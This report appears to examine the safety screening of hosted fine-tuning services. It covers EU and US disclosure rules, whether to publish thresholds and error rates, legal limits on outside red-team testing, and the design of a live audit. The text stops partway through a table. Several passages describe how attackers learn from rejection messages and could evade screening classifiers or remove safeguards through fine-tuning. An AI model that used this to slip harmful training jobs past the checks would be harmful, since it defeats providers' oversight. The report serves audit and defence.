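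The Commerce Department seems never to have finalized its proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, with text collected in March 2025. The proposal was based on an executive order from January 2021 and part of another from October 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024). President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed some of the legal basis for the part about AI training.

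Even a final rule might have missed many fine-tuning services. The 2021 order defines infrastructure services as those on which customers can run software they choose. Customers who rent graphics processors can do that, but those who only upload a file and start a fine-tuning job can't. Companies would also have sent their reports to the government, so the public would have learned little about how they vet customers.

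### Who must disclose what

| Law | Party reached | What it must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027) | The model's developer | Technical documentation; a summary of training content | AI Office and companies that build on the model; the public gets the summary |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (same dates) | The model's developer | Safeguards, which may include checks on tuning; serious incidents | AI Office; under the Code, the public gets at most a summary of the safeguards |
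| EU AI Act, major modifications (same dates) | A host or customer that uses more than a third of the original compute | The changes and new training data, plus systemic-risk duties where they apply | As for the original developer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring (from 2 December 2027) | Probably a host that tunes the model for such a system | Information the customer needs to comply | The customer |
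| Digital Services Act (since 17 February 2024) | Fine-tuning hosts, if they are hosting services: unsettled | Moderation methods; reasons for decisions; yearly figures and error indicators | The public, except that reasons go to the customer |
| California's SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Large frontier developers, not pure hosts | Risk framework and transparency reports; critical incidents | The public; incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services |
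| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers, probably not pure hosts | Risk documents; filed disclosures and safety incidents | The public; filings and incidents go to the state |
| U.S. customer-identification rule (proposed in January 2024, apparently never final) | Companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers | Certain large training runs by foreign customers | The U.S. government |

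## Does detailed disclosure help attackers?

Most of what customers, researchers and regulators want to know would give attackers little help. If a provider says that it screens training data, names the categories of harm and explains what happens after a failure, an attacker learns little more than a rejected customer already knows. Secrecy is much easier to justify for the prompts in a safety test, a working copy of the classifier, and monitoring that never shows the customer a verdict. A provider could reach level 5 on the disclosure scale by publishing either thresholds or measured error rates, but error rates are safer to publish.

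### Ciphers, armies and software

The argument for secrecy is that attackers who know what a check detects, and at what threshold, know what to avoid.

The classic reply comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a key in minutes, but replacing the whole design means new equipment and training for everyone who uses it. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find faults that the designers missed.

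Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't transfer neatly to fine-tuning. A good cipher stays secure even when attackers know how it works, but even the better of Egler and colleagues' auditors missed many harmful fine-tuning jobs. A provider whose check misses such jobs may reasonably want secrecy as a second layer. The provider also has no close equivalent of a cipher's secret key. It can change a threshold quickly, but it has few sensible values to choose from. Its test prompts are closer to a key, because it can write thousands of them and replace any that leak.

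In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders. Information that mainly helps defenders should be public, as open-source programmers believe, while information that mainly helps attackers should stay secret, as armies believe. Defenders should share information among themselves if it helps both sides a great deal, and hiding information that helps neither side achieves little.

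Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well against attackers who can keep trying. His *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004) lists three features that often distinguish computer security from physical security: many attacks, attackers who learn from each one, and attackers who talk to each other. Hosted fine-tuning has at least the first two. Jobs are cheap, and Microsoft doesn't charge for those that fail its checks. A provider can make repeated attempts harder by vetting accounts and closing those with several rejections, which would also make its secrets last longer.

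Swire conceded in a comment on the security specialist Shostack's blog that it is often hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Swire named surveillance as the one clear case for secrecy, which supports keeping some details of use-time monitoring private. Customers learn at once whether a file passed a training-data check, but if a system reviews their conversations afterwards, they may learn nothing until their account closes.

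### Is AI different from software?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against borrowing their views on disclosure from software security. They were responding to a debate that began in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, including that secrecy doesn't work.

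Those arguments depend on software being easy to repair. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw and spreads automatically. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits instead. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. No patch can stop people from recognizing each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases".

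Their conclusion concerns research that attackers could use directly, not descriptions of a company's safeguards. Their framework is more favourable to disclosure when a defender can impose a fix centrally, as a provider of hosted fine-tuning can. The provider can change a check on its own servers, and every later job then goes through the new version. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, estimates that the company can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. The provider loses this advantage once a customer downloads the tuned model.

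Disclosing a weakness is riskier when the weakness is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher explained how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. Shevlane and Dafoe use the case as a warning, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, points out that locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century, but there had been no public discussion that might have warned customers. Both points are fair, but a fine-tuning provider can fix a weakness more easily than a landlord can, because it can change its check centrally.

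Publication may do little for the largest companies' defences. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders would have the same knowledge anyway, and OpenAI already knows how its own checks work, so it would gain only if outsiders found faults and reported them. A small host with no check could gain more by copying a good design. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* expresses the hope that its detail will help others build similar protections.

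### What rejected customers already know

Any public detail should be compared with what an attacker can learn from one failed fine-tuning attempt. Microsoft publishes two sample rejection messages that name the failed categories. One is for training data that failed for hate, self-harm and violence, and the other is for a tuned model that scored too high for violence and self-harm. OpenAI also tells customers which categories a tuned model failed. So neither company can have much reason to hide those category names from the public.

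Unlike a rejection message, a complete list shows an attacker what it leaves out. But researchers and regulators need the same information to argue that the list is too short.

Some messages disclose more than the documentation does. Microsoft's message to Ayala had a field for the line numbers of sample harmful lines, although the field was empty in Ayala's post. Line numbers would help an attacker more than a list of categories would, since they show exactly what the check caught. They would also help an honest customer with 20,000 examples far more than the word "violence" would. Microsoft seems to have designed the message for that customer.

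OpenAI has been more guarded. Its message about a rejected text file, quoted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, names no category. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a customer posting as wguo6358 complained that OpenAI kept rejecting pictures of industrial sites. An OpenAI employee replied in 2024 that the company had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse" and was making them more specific.

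In this case the vagueness mostly hurt the customer, who at one point put the false positive rate at almost 80%. The rejections appear to have happened because some pictures incidentally included human faces, which OpenAI did not allow. OpenAI's documentation already listed that rule, so an attacker could have looked it up. The old message also didn't distinguish a banned image from one that OpenAI's servers couldn't download.

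OpenAI's messages improved. A customer in *We've added support for vision fine-tuning* quotes a message in which OpenAI said it had skipped 13 examples because they contained faces and people. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* now states that the company scans images before training and excludes any that show people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots). This disclosure is level 4 for images, but OpenAI's text fine-tuning guide remains at level 0 for data screening.

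In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, an OpenAI employee said the company still couldn't tell customers exactly which images it had skipped, unless an image was bad enough to block the whole file. But the same employee looked up wguo6358's file and listed 12 examples to check. The employee later admitted to not knowing "what I'm allowed to say or not say", which suggests that OpenAI had no clear rule on disclosure, or at least none that had reached the people who answered customers.

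### Six details, from existence to error rates

| Detail | What an attacker gains beyond a rejection message | What others gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a check exists | Almost nothing | Customers can plan for it; regulators have a statement to test |
| Categories of harm | A view of gaps in the list | Customers know which data might fail; researchers can point out missing harms |
| Consequences | The price of being caught again | Customers know what an honest mistake would cost |
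| Thresholds | Less trial and error | Customers can judge borderline files |
| The classifier | Private trials without limit, if the provider releases a copy | Customers can check their files first; researchers can count mistakes |
| Measured error rates | The odds of getting through, but no help with a particular file | Customers and regulators can compare providers |

Disclosing whether a check exists could help attackers in one situation, when a provider admits that it has none. If every host disclosed this, an attacker could pick one without a check. Silence doesn't protect such a host for long, though, because an attacker can find out by running a single cheap fine-tuning job.

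Publishing the consequences may even improve security. Swire lists deterrence as a possible effect of disclosure, and a rule that closes an account after two rejections can deter only people who know about it.

Thresholds are the hardest item to judge. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* lists four levels of severity, which are safe, low, medium and high. If Microsoft's training-data check uses the same scale, there are only three possible cut-offs, so hiding the cut-off protects very little. The rate of harmful answers that Microsoft accepts from a tuned model is harder to guess, because it could be almost any number. Even so, knowing that rate would help an attacker less than knowing the test prompts, which they could use to train a model to pass the test.

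Describing a classifier helps attackers much less than releasing it. Anthropic discloses that it uses language models to monitor prompts and answers in real time and runs more powerful classifiers afterwards, but an attacker can do little with that information. A working copy would let anyone test text indefinitely without risking an account. Shevlane and Dafoe cite research on Grover, a model that writes fake news. Articles that had passed the researchers' own detector were harder to detect, unless the researchers trained the detector on many more of them.

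OpenAI has nevertheless released safety classifiers that anyone can run. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares them with one of OpenAI's internal classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are truly harmful with the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. On one test set, the larger public model scored 82.9% and the internal one 82.8%. OpenAI evidently thinks it can release a good classifier safely. It doesn't say that it uses any of these classifiers to screen training files, and using a different one for that would prevent attackers from testing their files against it in advance.

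The argument for secrecy is weakest for error rates. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the accuracy of the company's free moderation tool for each category of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 would be perfect. These scores summarize performance across all possible thresholds, so they show which categories are weak but not which threshold OpenAI uses. For the same reason, a customer can't use them to work out how often the tool flags harmless text.

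Anthropic has also published test results without explaining how to repeat the attacks. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of its classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. Anthropic adds that the classifiers it deployed are smaller and may be easier to defeat. For most fine-tuning providers, publishing an error rate would be a less damaging admission.

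By contrast, OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe*, about a web page for trying out models, says only that it is better to "catch too much" than to miss something unsafe. Customers can expect false positives from this, but they can't tell whether the rate is one in 20 or one in 2,000.

### Partial disclosure

Microsoft already follows a compromise, as does OpenAI in its test of tuned models. They publish the categories they check for but keep the thresholds private. Publishing the categories barely weakens security, but without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how strict the checks are and wouldn't notice if either company loosened them.

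A provider could instead show the thresholds and test prompts to an auditor or regulator in confidence. This suits details that would help both attackers and defenders, which Swire recommends sharing among defenders. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office already receives much more information about the most powerful models than the public does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on redactions and on the selection of external reviewers and their access. However, the public has to trust the reviewer, and fewer people look for faults.

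Under confidential review, a reviewer with the full text can also tell whether a company removed a passage for security or commercial reasons, which readers of the redacted version can't do. Anthropic says it redacted its safeguards report to remove "information that could enable threat actors" and to protect proprietary information. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that sceptics of AI transparency raise both concerns. Swire's later *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats them as separate motives, because secrecy that helps a company compete may do nothing for security.

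Some evidence from software supports delaying publication. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that researchers disclosed fully with flaws they disclosed to a limited group. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached more of the possible targets, though the total volume of attacks didn't change. A delay therefore seems to give defenders time rather than permanent protection. It is unclear whether the same holds for filters, including spam filters, because their owners adjust them continually.

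Delaying disclosure makes sense when an outsider finds a specific fault that the provider can fix. It makes less sense for a threshold that stays in use for years, because there is no obvious date to publish it. OpenAI will have such a date in January 2027, when its self-serve platform stops taking fine-tuning jobs. It could then publish its thresholds and old test prompts at little risk, unless it still uses them elsewhere.

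The most useful compromise for ordinary customers would be to publish two overall error rates, one for harmful files and one for harmless files. Suppose a check catches 90 of 100 violent files but only 40 of 100 files containing malware. From the combined catch rate of 65%, attackers couldn't learn which kind of file is more likely to pass. Researchers couldn't see the weakness either, so the provider should give the breakdown to an auditor and publish it after improving the check. The provider can publish the false positive rate without this precaution, because knowing how often it rejects harmless files doesn't help anyone get a harmful file through.

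## May outsiders lawfully test these services?

Uploading harmful text to a fine-tuning service to test whether the service accepts it is probably not a crime in the United States if the text is legal to possess and the tester uses an ordinary account. But the tester may well break the provider's contract. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, bans benchmarking of Tinker, and a tester who breaks this rule could lose the account or, less probably, money. Child sexual abuse material is illegal to possess even for a test. The UK has passed a law that could let authorised testers work with such material, but that protection depends on further regulations.

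### What Tinker's terms forbid

Thinking Machines Lab lets Tinker's customers fine-tune models and "evaluate the performance" of the results, but its acceptable-use policy bans using Tinker "for benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service". A customer may therefore tune Qwen3-8B and measure how well it sorts support mail. Sending Tinker 100 harmful files to count how many it accepts would be evaluating the service itself, so the ban may apply.

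The clause containing the ban ends by forbidding any use to the company's "detriment or disadvantage", which would surely include a report that Tinker had accepted 80 of the 100 files. A researcher could argue that the ban is aimed at competitors, since the same clause forbids customers to build competing products, but its closing words are broader.

Thinking Machines Lab also forbids customers from hiding their identity or misrepresenting their affiliation. A tester could register under a real name and not announce the test, but the company might recognise a well-known research group and handle its files more carefully than other customers' files.

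Another clause bans bypassing measures that restrict access to Tinker or enforce limits on its use. A tester who uploads a plainly harmful file to see whether the service rejects it isn't bypassing any such measure, but disguising the same text to fool a filter might break the rule. A simple test of screening is therefore safer under these terms than a red-team attack. A file containing working malware is risky whether or not it is disguised, because the terms prohibit customers from sending malicious code through the service.

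Publishing the results could be a further breach. The company counts "all Services" as its confidential information, which customers must protect for five years after the agreement ends, or indefinitely for trade secrets. Information that is already public is exempt, but Tinker's response to a particular test file is not public until the tester publishes it. This reading may take a standard clause too literally, since the company also counts the terms themselves as confidential, yet publishes them on its website.

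Neither side may use the other's trade names in a publication without written consent, so a tester might need permission even to print the word "Tinker". Antonelli and colleagues named the service in their paper on removing models' safeguards. It is unclear whether they had permission.

Written permission would solve most of these problems. A customer can negotiate an enterprise agreement, which overrides the standard terms where the two conflict. The company's research grants might be another way to get permission.

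### Other providers' terms

Fireworks AI prohibits competitive benchmarking, according to ConductAtlas. The ban might not apply to a university that doesn't compete with Fireworks. It is unclear whether the other large providers have a similar ban, but some of their other rules would affect testers.

| Provider | Does it ban benchmarking? | Other rules that matter to a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab (Tinker) | Yes | No hidden identities or bypassing of restrictions; confidential service; confidential arbitration |
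| Fireworks AI | Yes, if competitive, according to ConductAtlas | No "harmful or objectionable" uses, according to ConductAtlas |
| Together AI | Not established | No illegal material or encouragement of crime |
| OpenAI | Not established | No training files meant to produce outputs that break its usage policies |
| Microsoft | Not established | Otherwise prohibited content allowed for training safety systems |
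| Amazon | Not established | Anthropic's usage policy also applies to Claude |
| Google | Not established | Suspension for severe or repeated abuse |

A provider's usage rules can forbid safety tests even if its terms have no benchmarking clause. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited independent research into the most sensitive flaws. A researcher has to ask a model for help with a crime to learn whether it will comply, and the usage rules ban that request.

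Microsoft's exception could cover a researcher training a classifier to recognise threats, but it is less likely to cover someone who uploads threats to test whether Microsoft's data check detects them.

### What a breach can cost

The most likely penalty for testing is a closed account. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had suspended the accounts of researchers doing good-faith work without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. In 2023, only two of ten leading developers gave users any justification when they enforced their usage policies, according to Klyman. Thinking Machines Lab can close an account without showing a breach, because either side may end the agreement at any time for any reason.

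Losing an account can disrupt researchers' other work, which often depends on the same access, so some avoid sensitive topics or wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Longpre and colleagues base this on informal discussions among themselves and their peers, which are good evidence that researchers worry about suspensions but don't show how often companies impose them.

A company could also bring a contract claim. Tinker's liability cap also protects customers, so a tester who ran only a few cheap jobs would generally owe no more than $100. But Thinking Machines Lab excludes wilful misconduct from the cap, and knowingly breaking the rules might count as that.

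The cap also doesn't apply to the customer's promise to cover the company's losses from a breach. An arbitrator might decide that this promise concerns only third-party claims, but a small research group would take a risk by relying on that.

Disputes go to confidential arbitration in San Francisco, so the public might never learn that a company had brought a claim against a researcher. The company may also seek an order to stop a customer from disclosing confidential information. For a tester with important findings, a ban on publication could be worse than paying damages.

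Criminal liability is less likely. The main U.S. computer misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter computers without authorization or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to obtain information from a computer doesn't violate the Act merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. A tester who uploads a file through the normal interface uses access that the provider sells to everyone. The risk is higher for someone who uses another person's account or returns under a false name after a ban.

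In 2022 the Justice Department also adopted guidelines that "good-faith security research should not be charged". Longpre and colleagues quote the department's definition of such research, which covers testing a computer solely to find or correct a security flaw. The tester must try to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

Counting the harmful files that a check misses fits this definition fairly well. Counting the harmless files that it rejects fits less well because a false positive is not obviously a security flaw, but a prosecutor seems unlikely to object to harmless uploads. The guidelines are for federal prosecutors and don't prevent a company from suing. It is unclear whether the department has changed them since 2022.

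### The Copyright Office's decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the U.S. Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In 2024 it refused an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

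The refusal hurts researchers less than it sounds, because an exemption is useful only if the ban applies, and the office's Suzy Wilson said the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, attributed researchers' difficulties to "third-party control of online platforms", according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help.

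The Hacking Policy Council, which had asked the Copyright Office to confirm that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201, was pleased with the reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the refusal as a clarification in researchers' favour. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, had wanted one for AI research similar to the existing one for security research.

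The office's reasoning doesn't prevent companies from suing under section 1201. Google sued SerpAPI, which sells access to Google's search results without permission, under that section. A judge dismissed the case but let Google refile, according to a July 2026 post in Techdirt's *dmca 1201* archive. The dispute was about copying search results, but a company could try a similar claim against a tester who tricked its filter. The tester could reply that the filter controls what customers may train on, not access to a copyrighted work.

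The security-research exemption remains in force, and nobody opposed its last renewal, according to the Federal Register (2024), the U.S. government's official journal. Supporters of the renewal cited work on voting machines and smartphones, which researchers can examine in their own laboratories. A fine-tuning service runs on the provider's computers, so the exemption may be less useful for testing one.

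In the current review, the U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026 that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on medical-device repair, which it will examine further. Renewal would extend the security-research exemption to October 2030. The office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* groups the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. It is unclear whether any of them concerns AI research. Comments are due between 7 December 2026 and 22 March 2027.

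### Material that is illegal to hold

A provider can exempt a tester from its own rules, but not from criminal law. This matters most for child sexual abuse material. A researcher can't legally collect abuse images to test whether a host screens for them, and a U.S. host that found them would have to report the researcher's upload like any other.

The same laws can stop companies from testing their own models. In November 2025 the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* stated that companies were "legally blocked" from checking whether an AI model could produce abuse images, or faced serious legal risk if they tried. They therefore couldn't tell whether a safeguard had failed or a repair had worked. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a speaker told the House of Lords that testers who created illegal images could face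 prosecution even if they were trying to make the model safer.

Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets a government minister create defences for authorised people who test whether technology can produce prohibited material. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it and charge fees. Breaking a condition could become a crime punishable by a fine.

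The power does not protect anyone until the minister makes regulations and Parliament approves them. It is unclear whether that has happened. The minister could then authorise individual testers without going back to Parliament, which the UK Government argued would let it approve new testers quickly. Under this arrangement, an independent auditor would need consent from both the government and the host.

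The government first planned to cover only tools for generating abuse images. *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower* explains that the government widened the power to include extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children. The last addition brings in language models, because they could produce that advice.

The Act could also cover the training files. Ministers may create a defence to offences that include possessing indecent photographs of children, as well as making them. Testing whether a fine-tuning service accepts such photographs would probably qualify, since a service that accepts them might help someone create more.

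A new offence in the Act also targets fine-tuning. Offenders already adapt ordinary image models by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The UK Government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions a web page that linked to adapted models depicting 128 named victims. The images these models produced were illegal, but as of May 2026 the models themselves were not.

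Under the new offence, adapting or possessing such a model will carry a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A tester whose tuning job succeeded could then commit a crime without generating any images. In the version of the Act available in August 2026, the offence had no starting date, but the power to protect testers was already in force.

The Act also provides a defence to the new offence for people who can prove that they acted to prevent or investigate crime. A safety tester without an authorisation might try to rely on it, but would have to make the argument after being charged.

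A full UK authorisation would be a defence to the UK offences on the list, but it would not override a contract or bind prosecutors in the United States, where most of these providers are based. An auditor without permission from every country involved has to leave this material out, so the audit can't show whether hosts catch it.

### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against good-faith research that follows its published rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not moderate or suspend researchers' accounts for doing such research. Both would cover any unwanted behaviour by a model, whereas the Justice Department's guidelines cover only security flaws.

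Companies could carry out the second promise by letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts to protect, or by suspending accounts as usual and giving researchers a transparent way to get them back.

A fine-tuning audit would need a slightly different promise, that the host will apply its usual checks and waive only the penalty. If the host stopped moderating a researcher's files, the researcher could no longer find out how it treats ordinary customers. Letting a university vouch for the accounts would help, because the host wouldn't need to know which customers were testers until the test was over.

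Testing may require permission from several companies. A researcher who fine-tunes Claude on Bedrock needs Amazon's permission and probably Anthropic's. On Tinker, the base model's developer may have its own rules, so a promise from the host alone would leave the researcher at some risk.

It is unclear whether any fine-tuning provider has made either promise.

Companies have reason to hesitate before promising to protect researchers, because an attacker whose file gets caught could claim to be one, and the file would look the same in both cases. But the promise would protect only people who follow the reporting rules, and a university could vouch for them in advance. An attacker who opened an account with a stolen card and doesn't mind losing it would also gain little from the promise.

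A company might also fear that researchers will publish a weakness before it can fix it. A safe harbour could reduce that risk by requiring researchers to notify the company before publishing. Researchers have no settled practice for giving notice. FAR.AI told some companies before publishing its attacks, while another team planned to tell OpenAI afterwards. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers were unsure whether to warn companies and how much detail to release.

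### Access programmes and bug bounties

Some companies have outsiders test their models, as Thinking Machines Lab did before releasing Inkling. Testers get clear permission, and sometimes better access than customers get, but the company chooses who takes part. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's employees helped researchers get into its programmes. Some applicants without connections never received an answer, possibly because OpenAI had too few people to read the applications.

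A researcher who hopes to be invited again may also soften a critical report. Longpre and colleagues therefore want these programmes to supplement independent testing, not replace it. They count attacks that remove safeguards through fine-tuning among the useful discoveries by outsiders.

Bug bounties are open to more people. OpenAI paid Kazdan and colleagues a bounty for their fine-tuning attack. It is unclear whether OpenAI's current programme, or any other, lists fine-tuning attacks as eligible.

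A bounty would be a poor way to fund an audit because it pays for successful attacks. If a tester found that a host had rejected 98 of 100 harmful files, they could claim a reward for at most the two it accepted. They would probably get nothing for finding that the host had also rejected 30 of 100 harmless files, though many customers would want to know that.

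## How could a comparative audit be designed?

An audit of fine-tuning providers could combine a document audit, which grades what each provider has published about its checks, with a live audit, which sends the same training files to every provider and records what happens. Comparing the results would show whether providers' practices match what they have published. A provider might state that it scans every file but accept 20 banned ones, or it might publish nothing about its checks and reject all 20. Researchers have already run similar tests on DNA manufacturers, advertising platforms and services that run language models.

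### Grading the documents

The auditor first saves dated copies of each provider's terms, guides and safety pages, because companies often change them. Two coders then read the same copies separately and grade each of the five checks from 0 to 5. They should finish before the live audit begins, so that a file rejected during the audit can't influence how they read an ambiguous sentence.

The auditor should publish how often the coders agreed, but a simple percentage can be flattering. Suppose they grade five checks at each of 12 services, and the auditor looks only at whether both put a check at level 3 or higher. They agree on 54 of the 60 grades, or 90%. If each coder answered "no" 48 times, though, they would agree 68% of the time by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

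κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.69 is respectable but less impressive than 90%. Many disagreements would probably be between levels 2 and 3, where the grade can depend on a single "may". The auditor should list those sentences and explain how the coders settled them.

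### The same base model at every host

In the live audit, every host should tune the same open-weight model with the same settings. Otherwise, a difference between hosts could come from the models. OpenAI, for example, seems to screen files more strictly for some base models than for others. Qwen3-8B is a reasonable candidate because researchers have already tuned it at Together AI and on Tinker.

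Two hosts can offer a model under the same name and still run it differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 services from nine providers that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They collected answers from each service and from the weights Meta had released, then measured how far apart the two sets were:

distance = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

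A service failed if this distance was larger than chance would explain. Each comparison used 200 or 250 answers from the service, and the researchers repeated it ten times to reduce the influence of luck. Eleven of the 31 services failed. Testing a service on one type of task cost less than $1.

Some differences between hosts are legitimate. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each service with two versions of the model, stored at different levels of precision, and failing the service only if it differed from both. *API-TAIL* (2026) sets its threshold using a wider range of settings that honest hosts might choose. An auditor of fine-tuning services could run a test like this before any tuning starts. A small difference in the base model shouldn't affect training-data screening, but it could affect whether the tuned model passes a safety test.

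### Choosing the files

The audit needs three groups of files, with perhaps 20 in each.

| Group | Example | What a rejection would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Questions about kitchen appliances, with polite answers | A false positive |
| Harmless but sensitive | Threatening messages, each labelled "threat" to train a classifier | A false positive, unless the host bans such data |
| Plainly banned but low in hazard | Requests for scam letters, each answered with a clumsy letter like those in any spam folder | A correct rejection |

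The banned files should break the rules of every host in the audit. Fraud is a better choice than surveillance, for example, because Thinking Machines Lab, Fireworks AI, Together AI and Nebius all forbid it, either by name or as a crime. Nebius also bans surveillance, but Together AI's terms don't specifically mention it.

None of the files should contain working malware, information about weapons or anything that is illegal to possess. This keeps the audit safe but limits what it can show. A host that screens only for weapons and child abuse might accept all 20 scam files even though its screening works as intended.

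Several reviewers should label the files without seeing each other's answers. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a similar process for DNA. Four developers of screening tools classified genetic sequences from three groups of controlled organisms, compared their results and settled conflicts by discussion. In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a U.S. non-profit, recommends testing companies only on clear cases. A fine-tuning audit could do the same by dropping any banned file that the reviewers dispute.

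The auditor should also send the banned files to a provider that is known to screen, such as Microsoft. If Microsoft accepts all of them, the files may be too mild to test any provider's screening. Microsoft's four harm categories don't include fraud, so some of the letters in them should also threaten violence against people who don't pay.

### Accounts and repeated runs

A 2022 test of election advertisements shows what can go wrong when several conditions change at once. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research team at New York University, and the campaign group Global Witness submitted the same 20 false ads, ten in English and ten in Spanish, to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. According to the team's *Summary of findings*, TikTok approved 18, while YouTube rejected all 20 and banned the testers' channel.

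Facebook approved five of the ads in the first run and seven in a second run two days later. Approvals of Spanish ads rose from two to five, while approvals of English ads fell from three to two. The testers had switched from a UK account to a US one between runs, so the results don't show whether the account, the country or chance caused the difference.

A fine-tuning audit could use ten accounts at each host, including new personal accounts, personal or other accounts with a history of ordinary jobs, and company accounts. Each account would submit two files from each group, in random order. The auditor would assign the files to the same types of account at every host and repeat the test two weeks later from the same accounts. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a similar plan that combines different kinds of customers with DNA sequences of different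 risk levels.

This comes to 120 jobs per host, or 480 for four hosts. At Stanford's price of under $5 for a much larger job, the training would cost less than $2,400. Spreading the files over ten accounts also means fewer results are lost if a host closes one. If all 20 banned files came from a single account and the host closed it after the third, the other 17 would be rejected regardless of their content.

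Results in one country or language may not hold in another. YouTube approved every false election ad in a Brazilian test that ran at the same time as the U.S. one. It also approved every ad in an Indian test but caught 14 of 16 in Ireland, according to Global Witness. TikTok approved all 16 of the Irish ads, while X blocked them all and suspended the testers' accounts, according to eNCA's *TikTok fails 'disinformation test' before EU vote, study shows*. An audit in English would therefore be weak evidence of how a host screens Spanish files.

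The auditor also has to record what each host could see about the customer. In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) describe ordering legal pieces of a controlled virus's DNA from 38 manufacturers. They used a pseudonym and the address of a non-profit with no laboratory, and law enforcement knew about the test. Thirty-six manufacturers shipped the DNA, and only one of those asked for proof that a third party had authorised the work.

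An industry group called the result misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders were linked to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). However, Esvelt (2024) testified to the U.S. Senate that the named customer had no ties to influenza research. If the companies did know about the link, they may have trusted this customer more than they would have trusted a stranger. A fine-tuning audit could avoid such a dispute by publishing the type of name, email address, payment method and account history that each host saw.

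### Recording what happens at each stage

A host can stop a harmful job at several points, so an audit needs to define "accepted" precisely. In 2024 Global Witness submitted eight false election ads to the same three platforms. TikTok approved four and Facebook one, RTÉ reported. A TikTok spokesman said the four ads "were incorrectly approved during the first stage of moderation" but did not run, according to Fortune (2024). In the 2022 test, the testers deleted their ads after approval to keep the public from seeing them, so they couldn't tell whether a later check would have caught the ads.

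| Stage | What to record | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
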